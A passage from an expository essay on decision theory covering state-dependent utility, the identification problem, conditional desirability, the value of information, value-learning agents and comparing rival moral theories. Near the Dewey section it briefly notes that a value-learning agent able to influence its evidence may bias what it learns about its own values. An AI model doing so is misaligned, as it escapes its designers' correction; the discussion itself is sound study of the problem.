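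| Ascetic | −x | It is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | It is certain not to happen |
| Downhearted | x/2 | It is half as likely as her recovery |

The cautious husband thinks his wife has an even chance of dying and a one in ten chance of being cured and home within a week. With a prize of $100, a bet on the quick recovery is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and a bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. With a prize of $9, the bets are worth 0.9 and 1.5. An observer who assumes he bets on whatever he thinks more likely would conclude from the $100 prize that he thinks the quick recovery more likely, and from the $9 prize that he thinks her death more likely.

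The cautious husband and the ascetic one violate Savage's axioms, so the theorist would at least notice that something was wrong. The other two satisfy every axiom. The downhearted husband also thinks the chances are even, but a bet of $x is worth 0.5x to him if it is on his wife's recovery and only 0.25x if it is on her death. He bets exactly like a man who values money equally in both cases and thinks she has a two in three chance of recovering. If his wife relied on the theorist's report, she would think he was more hopeful than he is.

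### Belief and care in the same number

The downhearted husband is an instance of a general problem. Suppose two agents can buy tickets for the same prize, where each ticket pays in one of two states and winning nothing has utility 0. The agents differ both in their credences (degrees of belief) and in how much they value the prize.

| | Credence in state 1 | Utility of prize | Weighted value | Credence in state 2 | Utility of prize | Weighted value |
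|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Second agent | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 | 25 | 5 |

Suppose two agents both prefer a ticket that pays a prize in state 2 to one that pays the same prize in state 1. The first agent thinks the two states are equally likely and finds the prize slightly more useful in state 2. The second thinks state 2 is unlikely but would find the prize five times as useful there.

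It would not help to offer them other prizes, if the second agent's utilities are always 0.625 times the first agent's in state 1 and 2.5 times in state 2. In general, take any credence p(s) in a state and any utility u. Replace the credence by another positive number q(s), making sure that the new credences still add up to 1, and multiply every utility in that state by p(s)/q(s). The weighted value stays the same:

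q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u = p(s) × u.

Every act has the same expected utility under both descriptions, so choices between acts cannot distinguish them. This is the identification problem. Savage's theorem yields unique probabilities only if utilities are assumed to be the same in every state. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that choices could not confirm this assumption. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* objects that requiring preferences to be independent of the state excludes many situations where one would like to apply the theory.

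Assuming that money has constant value doesn't settle an agent's probabilities, because the result depends on which currency is assumed to be constant. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed this in 1990 with an example. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if E occurs and two dollars if it doesn't, and an agent is indifferent between any dollar prize on E and the same dollar prize on not-E. If a dollar has the same value to her whether or not E occurs, she thinks E has probability 1/2. But one euro on not-E is two dollars on not-E, which she finds as good as two dollars on E, and that is two euros on E. If it is instead the euro that has constant value, she thinks not-E is twice as likely as E, so E has probability 1/3. Both accounts fit the same choices, and those choices satisfy Savage's axioms.

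For many purposes this doesn't matter, since either description predicts which tickets the agent will buy. It does matter when someone needs the agent's beliefs alone. For example, the economist Jacques Drèze mentions the common view that medical decisions should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities. This is impossible if we know only the product of each person's probabilities and utilities.

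It also matters when the agent can influence the state. If both agents hold a ticket that pays in either state and can raise the probability of state 2 by 0.1, the first gains 0.1 × (10 − 8) = 0.2 and the second gains 0.1 × (25 − 5) = 2, so the second would put ten times as much into the effort. Grant and Karni point out that an employer who attributes the wrong beliefs and utilities to an agent may design an incentive contract that leads the agent to act against the employer's interests.

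### Three ways to separate them

Savage replied to Aumann by redescribing the outcomes. Mr Smith might get "$50 and she has died" or "$50 and she has recovered", rather than just $50, and these can have different utilities. This fits the definition of an outcome as a complete description of what the agent cares about. But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every act, meaning every way of assigning outcomes to states, so Mr Smith would have to rank an act that gives him "$50 and she has recovered" even in the states where the operation kills her. Baccelli adds that the reply makes state-dependent utility impossible to express, although economists who study insurance find nothing strange in the idea that money is worth more or less to someone who has fallen ill.

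A second approach is to ask the agent about hypothetical chances. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) requires an agent's actual preferences to be consistent with those he would have under a stipulated probability distribution over the states. One might ask Mr Smith to suppose that his wife has an even chance of surviving, and to say what sum if she dies would be worth as much to him as $50 if she lives. The downhearted husband says $100. His answer doesn't depend on his own opinion of her chances, so it shows that money would be worth half as much to him after her death. In his actual bets, he values a prize on her recovery at twice the same prize on her death. The difference in utility fully explains that ratio, so he must think her chances are even.

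However, these preferences are not choices. The full theory requires Mr Smith to compare prospects that give his wife different chances of survival, but nobody can offer him a different chance. Baccelli accepts this and concludes that one can identify beliefs only if preference means more than choice. The devastated husband's hypothetical preferences show that he wouldn't care about money after her death, so his indifference to bets on it is no evidence that he thinks it impossible. But even with these preferences, his opinion of her chances stays unknown, because he would bet in the same way whatever he believed about them.

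Drèze wanted to keep using choices as evidence, and looked for situations in which the agent can influence the event. These situations can provide evidence that ordinary bets can't, although the agent's influence usually makes beliefs harder to measure. For example, if an archer will win $100 for missing a target, we can't infer much about his aim from his eagerness to bet, because he can miss on purpose.

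Drèze's example is a sailor crossing the Atlantic, who may meet no storm, a storm with minor damage, or a storm that breaks his mast. Taking a crew makes a broken mast less likely relative to minor damage. Suppose a change in his bets raises his winnings in both storm states and is worth as much to him with a crew as without one. Since the crew shifts probability from one storm state to the other, the change can be worth the same only if it adds equal utility in both. This gives a common unit for measuring utility in the two states, as long as having a crew doesn't alter what money is worth to him in each. The crew doesn't affect whether there is a storm, so it can't provide a common unit for the storm states and the calm one. A weather forecast can, provided the sailor accepts the weather office's figures for how likely each forecast is.

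Drèze and Rustichini held, in a survey of the field, that choices can separate beliefs from utilities only as far as the agent can influence the states. Baccelli (2019) disputes this, using agents who don't maximise expected utility as a counterexample. Some cautious agents have a set of probability distributions and judge each act by the one least favourable to that act. They behave as though the probabilities depended on the act, even though they can't influence the states, and under some assumptions this behaviour reveals their beliefs. Baccelli agrees that ordinary choices can't separate beliefs from utilities when an agent maximises expected utility and has no influence over the states.

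### Giving the event its own value

In Savage's theory, only outcomes have utilities and only events have probabilities, so it has no direct way to express that Mr Smith dreads his wife's death. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the distinction. In his theory, the agent assigns both a probability and a desirability to propositions, which include events such as "it rains" and outcomes such as "I get tea". A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is given that the proposition is true. Suppose rain has desirability −2 if the hosts move the party indoors and −10 if they don't, and that if it rains they will move it with probability 0.75. The desirability of rain is then 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × (−10) = −4.

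The philosopher Richard Bradley extended this to conditional attitudes. In *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (2006), he defines the desirability of H given E as

V(H | E) = V(E and H) − V(E) + V(⊤),

where ⊤ is a proposition that is certain to be true and has desirability 0. The formula takes the desirability of E and H together and removes what E contributes by itself. Suppose Mr Smith assigns −100 to his wife's death and +100 to her recovery, thinks the two equally likely and expects no money. If he assigns −95 to her dying and his winning $50, the money has desirability 5 given her death, though he would hate to hear that news. If he assigns 110 to her recovering and his winning $50, the money has desirability 10 given her recovery.

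A bet is a prospect of the form "if E, then H". In Bradley's theory, its value is V(H | E) times the probability of E. A $50 bet on her death is worth 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 to Mr Smith, and the same bet on her recovery is worth 5. The values of her death (−100) and her recovery (+100) don't enter either calculation. Mr Smith's dread of her death doesn't affect his bets, however strong it is, because no bet makes her death more or less likely.

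Bradley shows that Savage and Jeffrey were describing different prospects and that both theories are special cases of his. An act in Savage's theory is a combination of conditionals, such as "if it rains I stay dry, and if not I carry an umbrella for nothing", so the weights are the probabilities of rain and of dry weather. A proposition in Jeffrey's theory is true or false, so the weights are the probabilities of the ways it could be true, given that it is true. Jeffrey's approach doesn't avoid the identification problem for someone who can observe only choices. Mr Smith can say how he would rank pieces of news about his wife, but he can't choose which he will receive.

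### Supposing, learning and bringing about

A conditional preference can differ from the preference the agent would have after learning that the event had occurred. *Conditional desirability* (Bradley 1999) treats conditional attitudes as part of the agent's present attitudes, which come from considering the possibility that the condition is true. Suppose a man who loves surprises may have friends waiting at his house with a surprise party. On the supposition that they are there, he would rather go straight home than stop to buy a better shirt. If he learned about the party, it would no longer surprise him, and he might as well buy the shirt. The two preferences often agree. In the umbrella example, they agree only because knowing that it will rain doesn't affect how wet one gets.

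Learning that an event has occurred also differs from making it occur. Jeffrey's desirabilities measure how welcome a piece of news would be, and *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals* (Bradley, 1998) interprets preferences between sentences in the same way. As Huttegger (2021) explains, Jeffrey turned this into a theory of choice by identifying each option with the proposition that the agent selects it, and telling her to select the most desirable. But an act can be good news without causing anything good. For example, a patient would be glad to hear that the hospital had cancelled her next appointment, since hospitals do that when people are well, but cancelling it herself would not make her any healthier. One can defend Jeffrey by replying that she would know why she had cancelled, so she would learn nothing about her health from it. Causal decision theorists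 prefer to build the distinction between news and effects into the theory, by counting only what an act causes.

The sure-thing principle also depends on the distinction. A student would rather go to the cinema this evening than revise if she is going to pass tomorrow's exam, and also if she is going to fail. Both conditional preferences are sensible, but it doesn't follow that she should go, because revising makes her more likely to pass. The businessman's argument works only because buying a house won't affect who wins the election.

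### What two conditional rankings leave open

Suppose that all we know about an agent is how she ranks lotteries over her options given E and how she ranks them given not-E. Let the utility function U_E represent the first ranking and U_N the second. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, each is unique only up to its scale and offset. Applying the same scale and offset to both changes nothing, so we can hold U_E fixed and write the second function as a·U_N + b, where a is positive. The two rankings tell us nothing about a or b. If she gives E probability p(x) when she chooses option x, the expected utility of x is

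EU(x) = p(x)·U_E(x) + (1 − p(x))·[a·U_N(x) + b].

How much a and b matter depends on what the agent knows about E and whether she can affect it. For example, an employee whose firm may post her to Lisbon can enrol in a Portuguese course or a sailing course. Before we apply a and b, the Portuguese course has utility 1 if the firm posts her and 0 if she stays, and the sailing course has the reverse.

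| Situation | Expected utility of Portuguese | Expected utility of sailing |
|---|---|---|
| She knows that she is going | 1 | 0 |
| She knows that she is staying | b | a + b |
| She has a 0.6 chance of going, whatever she does | 0.6 + 0.4b | 0.4a + 0.4b |
| She has a 0.8 chance of going if she takes Portuguese, 0.6 if she takes sailing | 0.8 + 0.2b | 0.4a + 0.4b |

If she knows whether E occurs before she makes any choice, then p(x) is 1 for every option or 0 for every option, and only one of the functions applies. She takes Portuguese if she is going. If she is staying, she takes sailing, and neither the scale nor the offset affects this choice, since a + b is greater than b for any positive a.

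If she doesn't know and can't affect it, p is the same for all her options, and the difference between two of them is

EU(x) − EU(y) = p·[U_E(x) − U_E(y)] + (1 − p)·a·[U_N(x) − U_N(y)].

The offset b cancels because she gets it with probability 1 − p whatever she chooses, but the scale a still matters. She should take Portuguese if a is below 1.5 and sailing if it is above. When both rankings favour the same option, a doesn't affect her choice, as in the businessman's case. When they disagree, she needs to know how much the choice of course would matter to her in each case, and neither ranking contains that information. An observer couldn't recover it from her choice either, because the formula contains a only in the product (1 − p)·a. She might choose sailing because she doubts that the firm will send her or because she cares a great deal about sailing.

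Now suppose the firm is more likely to send someone who has enrolled in Portuguese. The probability differs between her options, and the difference becomes

EU(x) − EU(y) = p(x)·U_E(x) − p(y)·U_E(y) + a·[(1 − p(x))·U_N(x) − (1 − p(y))·U_N(y)] + b·[p(y) − p(x)].

When b is positive, the last term favors the option that makes E less likely, and when b is negative, it favors the one that makes E more likely. With a at 1 and b at 0, she prefers Portuguese by 0.8 to 0.4. If b rises to 3, she prefers sailing by 1.6 to 1.4, although neither of her conditional rankings has changed. She takes the sailing course partly to avoid being sent abroad. A large enough b would outweigh any difference between the courses. The scale also matters, since with b at 0 she would switch to sailing once a passed 2.

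Setting the offset b to 0 doesn't make her neutral about the posting, because the zero of each function is arbitrary. With a at 1 and b at 0, she would prefer to go if she had taken Portuguese and to stay if she had taken sailing. So anyone who specifies an agent with two utility functions also gives it preferences about which one applies, intentionally or not. Choosing the scale a requires a way to compare the rival utility functions. A designer may choose the offset b, or vary it from option to option, to remove the agent's reason to interfere with the event.

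An agent's earliest relevant choice determines which of these situations she is in. If the employee has to pay for one of the courses before the firm announces its decision, the scale matters even though lessons start afterwards. The situation can also depend on how she makes decisions. Suppose enrolling in Portuguese has no effect on the firm, but those who enrol tend to be ambitious employees it had already decided to send. In Jeffrey's theory, p(x) is the probability of E given the news that she chooses x, so it differs between the courses and the offset affects her choice. A causal decision theorist would use the same p for both courses, so the offset would cancel.

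## What does it mean for an agent to be uncertain about its own utility function?

When the firm decides, the employee who may go to Lisbon will find out which of her two rankings applies. An agent's utilities can also depend on a fact settled long ago. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty* describes an agent for which eating cake has utility 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy, and 10 if it was the other way round. This agent has a meta-utility function, which divides possible worlds into two groups, each with its own utility function. Historical evidence bears on which group contains the actual world.

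Who shot whom doesn't affect how cake tastes. Only the meta-utility function connects the two, and a different agent with the same evidence might not care about the shooting.

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that Oswald was the killer. Cake then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 10 = 8.1. If pie has utility 9 in either case, the agent takes the pie. According to Arbital, such an agent will want to look into political history, but it has a reason to do so only if the answer could change a choice. Here it could, because the agent would switch to cake and gain 1 if it discovered that Kennedy shot Oswald. The answer is therefore worth at most 0.05. If pie had utility 7, the agent would choose cake in either case and would have no reason to investigate.

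### The ideal target

An agent's current estimate of its utility function can differ from its ideal target, the function it would reach with all accessible evidence. Arbital's *Ideal target* gives an example in which chocolate has utility 8 if the sky is blue and 5 if it isn't. The sky is blue, so chocolate has utility 8 in the ideal target. An agent that has never been outside and thinks the sky is equally likely to be blue or not would value chocolate at 6.5. Seeing the sky would raise its estimate to 8 and leave the ideal target unchanged.

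Arbital also describes the ideal target as the utility function that holds in the actual world. The two descriptions agree whenever the evidence is good enough to identify that function. Otherwise, the agent can reach only the function that the accessible evidence supports.

The ideal target is only as good as the meta-utility function behind it. If a designer linked chocolate to the colour of the sky by mistake, the ideal target still values chocolate at 8, and learning more about the sky won't correct the mistake.

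### When no evidence can settle the question

Suppose a fair quantum coin lands inside a sealed box, and explosives then destroy it. The right utility function is U₁ if the coin landed heads and U₂ if it landed tails. Arbital claims that an agent that sees no way of ever finding out how the coin landed will behave as if it were certain of one utility function, 0.5U₁ + 0.5U₂.

This follows from the arithmetic of expected utility. Nothing the agent observes depends on the coin, so it can't do one thing if the coin landed heads and another if it landed tails. Its credences also stay at one half for ever. For every option x, now or later, it therefore computes

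EU(x) = 0.5·U₁(x) + 0.5·U₂(x),

and an agent with only the averaged function would compute the same number. Let U₁ give A utility 10 and B utility 0, and let U₂ give A utility 0 and B utility 6. The averaged function gives A 5 and B 3, so the agent always takes A. If we add a compromise, C, with utility 5.5 under both functions, it always takes C, although an agent that knew how the coin had landed would never do so.

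*Probabilities, weights, and expectations* makes the same point about reward functions, which score an agent's behaviour. An agent that has to maximise 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂ can read the halves as probabilities that each function is right, or as weights for how much each one matters. If it expects to learn nothing more about the question, it acts the same way on either reading. Its behaviour also doesn't show which functions it is unsure between. An agent that gives equal credence to 1.5R₁ − 0.5R₂ and 1.5R₂ − 0.5R₁ would make the same choices, because their average is also 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂.

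One reader of *Probabilities, weights, and expectations* replied that he would work out the weights by doing something that R₁ and R₂ score differently and measuring his reward. This would work for someone who can feel the difference, but for him the feeling is evidence, so the question was always one that evidence could settle.

The uncertainty collapses into one averaged function only if the agent has no way of finding out how the coin landed and no option whose results depend on it. Suppose A and B are gifts to a distant town from which the agent will never hear. Before the toss, the agent could have set up a machine in the box to send A on heads and B on tails. That plan has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, even though the agent will never learn what the town received. The averaged function gives the plan only 4, the value of an even chance of A or B.

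### What an answer is worth

Now suppose the agent can find out which function is right before it chooses between A and B.

| Plan | If U₁ is right | If U₂ is right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A now | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Take B now | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Find out, then choose | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Without an answer, the best the agent can do is 5, so it should be willing to give up as much as 3 to get one. Asking helps only if U₂ is right, because the agent would otherwise have taken A and got nothing. If U₁ is right, it takes A whether or not it asks.

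Unreliable evidence is worth less. Suppose an adviser names the right function eight times in ten. When she names U₁, the agent takes A, which now has an expected utility of 8. When she names U₂, it takes B, with an expected utility of 4.8. The average is 6.4, so her advice is worth 1.4. If she were right only six times in ten, her advice would be worth nothing, because the agent would take A whichever function she named. Even when she named U₂, A would have an expected utility of 4 and B only 3.6.

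These figures assume that a unit of U₁ counts as much as a unit of U₂. Multiplying U₂ by ten leaves its ranking of lotteries unchanged, but the agent would then take B if it couldn't ask, and the answer would be worth 5. Boutilier (2003) warns that decisions based on a probability distribution over utility functions are sensitive to the exact representation of those functions.

Under either candidate utility function alone, asking is worth less than taking that function's preferred option at once. Under U₁, asking leads to A half the time and B the other half, for an average of 5, while taking A at once gives 10. Under U₂, asking is worth 3 and taking B at once is worth 6. If the agent averaged the two values for asking, it would get 4, which is less than the 5 it expects from taking A. The table gives 8 for asking because it uses each function only in the worlds where that function is right.

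In *The Value of Normative Information*, Russell (2021) finds the same pattern when an agent is unsure how to make decisions. Rita can keep a sticker, which has utility 32, or stake it on a fair coin toss for a mug with utility 96. She doesn't know whether to maximise expected utility or to follow a risk-averse rule, which in this gamble squares the probability of winning. An oracle can tell her which rule is correct.

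| Option | Expected utility | Risk-averse rule | Each rule judging only the cases where it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle, then choose | 40 | 22 | 40 |

Both rules rank asking below gambling, so a method that follows them whenever they agree cannot recommend asking. If each rule is applied only to the cases where it is correct, asking ranks highest. Russell treats this way of ranking the options as a rival to both rules, since it recommends asking and neither of them does.

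Doubt about the decision rule causes a further problem. In another of Russell's examples, Rico can take a guaranteed utility of 23 or a gamble. If expected utility theory is correct, the gamble also yields 23. If the risk-averse rule is correct, the gamble depends on two coin tosses. It yields 32 if the first lands tails, and either 96 or 0, depending on the second, if the first lands heads. Before either toss, the gamble is worth 22 under the risk-averse rule, so Rico should take the guaranteed 23. But if he sees the first coin land, the gamble is worth 24 under that rule after heads and 32 after tails, so he should gamble either way. By his present standards, he therefore does better not to look at the coin. An agent that always values learning which rule is correct must sometimes avoid learning an ordinary fact, as long as it thinks the risk-averse rule might be correct.

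Russell finds this conflict puzzling and doesn't settle which kind of information should take priority. The conflict doesn't arise for an agent that is certain it should maximise expected utility and is unsure only how good various outcomes are. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that is sure to respond to it by maximising expected utility. His theorem covers the choice between A and B, provided asking doesn't affect which utility function is right.

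### A value-learning agent

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an artificial agent that works out what to value as it goes along. He was looking for an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises the rewards it receives, because he argued that this goal doesn't match human goals. His value learner has a pool of candidate utility functions. In simplified notation, it chooses the action a for which this sum is highest:

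V(a) = Σₕ P(h | past, a) · Σ_U P(U | h)·U(h)

The terms are as follows:

- h is a possible interaction history, a full record of what the agent does and observes from beginning to end.
- P(h | past, a) is the probability of that history, given what has happened so far and that the agent does a next.
- P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given all the evidence in that history.
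- U(h) is the utility of the history according to U.

For each history, the inner sum averages the candidate utilities, weighted by each candidate's probability given that history. The outer sum averages these results over the histories the action might lead to.

In the earlier example, a history in which the agent takes A without asking contains no evidence about which candidate utility function is right. Each keeps a probability of one half, so the history is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the agent asks, learns that U₁ is right and takes A, then P(U₁ | h) is 1 and the history is worth 10. If it asks, learns that U₂ is right and takes B, the history is worth 6. These two histories are equally likely once it asks, so asking is worth 8, which gives the agent a reason to learn without a separate instruction to be curious.

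This works because the formula evaluates each history using all the evidence it contains, including evidence the agent hasn't seen yet. Suppose the agent instead judged its future by its present credences. Taking A would be worth 5 and taking B would be worth 3, whether or not the agent had asked first. Asking leads to each half the time, so it would be worth 4, and the agent would refuse to ask. *Reward function learning* calls such an agent change-averse and shows that it is inconsistent over time. It will use its new credences once it has them, but beforehand it would prefer that its future self keep using the old ones.

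The formula doesn't specify where P(U | h) comes from. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) obtains it by treating rewards as evidence. A chess program, for example, may be uncertain at first about which positions are good. It starts with a probability for each candidate utility function and updates these probabilities as it receives rewards. The observed reward may be misleading, so the paper distinguishes it from an inner reward, which is better evidence about the true utility function.

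### The rule that the agent doesn't doubt

Dewey says that a value learner can learn any utility function if its designers tell it what counts as evidence about that function. In the formula, P(U | h) represents this information. The agent may be unsure which U is right, but it is certain how a given history should change its beliefs about U. In the cake example, the corresponding rule is that cake has utility 8 if Oswald did it and 10 otherwise, and no discovery about the shooting could show that this rule is wrong.

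A household robot might have a rule that treats its owner's praise as evidence that it has done something valuable, when the owner is only being polite. If the rule allows for polite praise, the robot can work this out from the circumstances in which she gives it. Otherwise, more praise only makes the robot more confident, and nothing it observes will count as a sign that it should have paid attention to something else. By contrast, someone with a bad method of forecasting the weather can notice when it rains on a day he expected to be dry.

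The designer could make the robot unsure about the rule as well. She might write two rules, P₁ and P₂, and give them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The robot would then use

P(U | h) = 0.7·P₁(U | h) + 0.3·P₂(U | h),

which is also a fixed rule. She could let the weights change with the evidence, but then she would need to specify how. However many levels she adds, the robot uses the top one without questioning it.

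Philosophers face a similar regress when they ask how to act under moral uncertainty, since one can doubt any answer to that question. Russell replies that what a person should do depends on which theory is correct, whether or not she knows it. This ends the regress, but she may be unable to tell whether she has acted correctly. A program's regress ends with the rule its designer wrote, even if that rule is wrong.

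The fixed rule also determines whether the agent treats an attempt to correct it as evidence about its utilities. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) describes an agent as selecting its future values when it updates its current ones, so an agent that can influence the evidence may have a reason to bias what it learns.

### Uncertain values or one complicated utility function?

Because the rule is fixed, the inner sum in Dewey's formula depends only on the history. We can give it a name:

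W(h) = Σ_U P(U | h)·U(h)

The value learner maximises the expected value of W and has no doubts about W, so one can say that it was never uncertain about its utility function. It has a single, complicated function and is uncertain only about facts. The cake-eater also has a single function, which gives utility 8 to "cake, and Oswald did it" and 10 to "cake, and it was the other way round". It reads history books to learn a fact that bears on its choice. Similarly, the woman at the garden party can know how much she enjoys tea in the rain without having seen the forecast.

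This reading has much in its favour. It explains everything the agent does, including its interest in evidence, using only ordinary expected utility. It also explains the sealed coin, since an uncertainty that can never affect a choice reduces to an average. And it gives us reason to doubt that a value learner will eventually question its own goals, because W stays the same however much the agent learns.

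The opposing reading starts from the fact that W is hard to describe without mentioning the candidates. An observer who knows that the agent is unsure between U₁ and U₂ can predict that it will give something up for an answer, how much it will give up, and that it will switch from A to B if the answer is U₂. An observer with only a list of W's values, one for each history, would have to work out the same pattern from the list. The switch is also large, since the agent used to prefer A to B and would now make sacrifices to get B instead of A. *Value learners and wireheading* accordingly describes Dewey's agent as having a value system that can change. Armstrong mentions that one could even model value learning as a series of agents instead of a single agent with a probability distribution.

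The existence of W also doesn't show that the uncertainty is unreal, because even the blinking vending machine has a utility function of that kind.

Both readings give every history the same number, so no choice the agent makes could distinguish them. But a designer who thinks of the agent as certain of W will ask whether W is what she wanted, while one who thinks of it as uncertain will ask whether the right function is among the candidates and whether the evidence would lead the agent to it. The last two questions are easier to answer separately, which is a good practical reason to talk about uncertainty. Still, the agent is uncertain about its values only in the sense that it doesn't know a fact that determines them under its own fixed rule.

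People's doubts about their values often seem to go further. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. At first each sees only two possibilities, sharing it or fighting over it, and values them equally. On reflection, the arborist realises she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker realises he mainly wants the rind. Both then prefer one way of sharing the orange to fighting over it, but like another way of sharing it less than fighting.

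London and Mohseni prove that such reflection has positive expected value if the agent's present value for an option equals the value she expects to give it after reflecting, and she is unsure how her reflection will turn out. Suppose an option has utility 5, and she expects to find that it comes in two equally likely versions, one worth 8 and the other 2, though she can't yet tell them apart. Choosing without reflection gives her an expected utility of 5, but if she reflects first, she can choose the version worth 8. The theorem assumes that reflection is free and that she can choose between the versions once she can tell them apart.

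London and Mohseni argue that refining one's values isn't just learning facts, partly because refining values tends to help both sides in a conflict, while extra information about facts can do harm. The orange example doesn't establish this by itself, because the arborist may always have wanted seeds and failed to notice that an orange can be divided that way. In that case, she discovered an option rather than a value.

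Still, her position differs from that of Dewey's agent, which *Value learning* describes as considering all possible utility functions and weighting them by their probabilities. That agent starts with the function it will end up with among those it considers, and with a rule for recognising it. The arborist has to distinguish seeds from rind before she can have a view about which she prefers. And someone who wonders whether she cares enough about animals may not know what would count as evidence either way, and the formula for W has no term for that doubt.

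## How can rival utility functions be put on one scale?

An agent that averages two utility functions needs an exchange rate between their units. Suppose it has a credence of 0.52 in U₁ and 0.48 in U₂, and must choose one of three options.

| Option | U₁ | U₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 3 |

With the numbers taken at face value, A has expected utility 0.52 × 10 = 5.2, B has 0.48 × 6 = 2.88 and C has 0.48 × 3 = 1.44, so the agent takes A. A utility function's scale is arbitrary, so doubling every number in U₂ leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. But B then has 0.48 × 12 = 5.76, and the agent takes B. If all we know about each function is how it ranks lotteries, neither calculation is better than the other. The weighted average is meaningful only once we specify how many units of U₁ a unit of U₂ is worth.

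If we call that number k, the agent prefers A to B when 5.2 is greater than 2.88k, which means k is below about 1.81. Above that, it prefers B. The offsets don't matter, because the agent can't affect which function is right.

Two well-known methods calculate k from the functions themselves. The first makes their ranges equal. The best and worst options are 10 apart under U₁ and 6 apart under U₂, so k is 10/6, or about 1.67. The second makes their variances (the average squared distance from the mean) equal. U₁ has a mean of 3.33 and a variance of (44.4 + 11.1 + 11.1)/3 = 22.2, while U₂ has a mean of 3 and a variance of (9 + 9 + 0)/3 = 6. Multiplying a function by k multiplies its variance by k², so k is the square root of 22.2/6, or about 1.92.

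| Method | k | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers as written | 1 | 5.2 | 2.88 | 1.44 | A |
| U₂ doubled | 2 | 5.2 | 5.76 | 2.88 | B |
| Equal ranges | 1.67 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 | A |
| Equal variances | 1.92 | 5.2 | 5.54 | 2.77 | B |

### Comparing moral theories

Most work on this problem concerns people who are unsure which moral theory is true. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do, but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. The book uses "choiceworthiness" to mean the strength of the reasons for an option. By default, it advises her to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is an option's average choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by her credence in each.

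This rule accounts for both how probable a theory is and how much is at stake if it is true. Podgorski illustrates the appeal of such rules in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* with the example of Ginny, who can order chicken or falafel and doesn't know whether animals have moral status. If she thinks eating meat is probably deeply wrong, ordering the chicken seems reckless, like giving a patient a drug that will probably kill him.

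The rule needs a value for k, and sometimes one is obvious. Suppose two versions of utilitarianism agree about every choice that affects only humans, but only one counts the welfare of animals. Saving a human life presumably matters equally on both, which fixes k. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues more generally that the way to compare theories should come from their content, including the claims that underlie their value judgements.

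Agreement between theories isn't always enough to put them on one scale. Prioritarianism gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. MacAskill and colleagues compare it with utilitarianism using two people, Annie and Betty, who would each gain nine years of life from a drug. Both theories imply that saving both is twice as good as saving one, so one might use the value of saving one as a common unit. Suppose utilitarianism counts years lived and prioritarianism counts their square root. If Annie and Betty are 16, saving one adds 9 on the first theory and √25 − √16 = 1 on the second. If they are 64, it adds 9 on the first and about 0.54 on the second. A unit of prioritarian value is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units if they are 16 and about 16.5 if they are 64.

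The philosopher Jacob Ross suggests working backwards from choices to a common scale. On his account, saying that Ginny's choice matters a hundred times as much if animals count means, among other things, that she should avoid meat once her credence that they count passes about 0.01. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, objects that this is circular if the aim is to find out what she should do. He allows that the method could make a set of such judgements consistent, but he has few of them to start with and suspects the same of most readers.

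### Very high stakes

Even an exchange rate that looks natural can give one theory almost all the influence over a decision. Hedden considers someone unsure whether the value of a population is its total happiness or its average happiness. A policy would raise the population from 6 to 24 billion but halve average happiness, which is now x. The total rises by 24 billion × x/2 − 6 billion × x = 6 billion × x, while the average falls by x/2. If she puts these numbers on the same scale, she should support the policy unless she thinks the average view is more than 12 billion times as probable as the total view.

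Multiplying the average view's numbers by 12 billion would balance the two views for this policy. But the total view would still dominate for a large enough population, and the average view would dominate for smaller increases. Hedden thinks any choice of multiplier is arbitrary. According to MacAskill and colleagues, Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord studied such cases in depth and are inclined to accept that one view dominates the other. That would be reasonable if we had independent grounds for the exchange rate, since a small chance of disaster can rightly settle a decision, but it is harder to accept when the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

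Infinite values make comparison harder. If an absolutist theory gives murder a value of minus infinity, any credence in that theory above zero outweighs every finite consideration. One could avoid infinity by not assigning numbers to the theory's prohibitions, but then they can't be included in an average across theories.

Some less extreme theories don't fit either. Many people think that giving to charity is admirable but optional. On this view, you may either keep $1,000 or give it online, and you may either keep it or send it by slow post, but giving it online is better than posting it. This is a preferential gap, so no single utility function represents the view. Hedden points out that scoring giving and keeping as equal would also be a mistake, because even a tiny credence in a mild egoism would then favour keeping the money.

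### An equal say

Where nothing settles the exchange rate, one can look for a rule that doesn't favour any of the theories. Ted Lockhart proposed treating each theory's best available option as equally choiceworthy, and likewise each theory's worst. This method of equal ranges is like an election in which everyone scores the candidates from 0 to 10, so a theory doesn't gain influence when its author uses bigger numbers.

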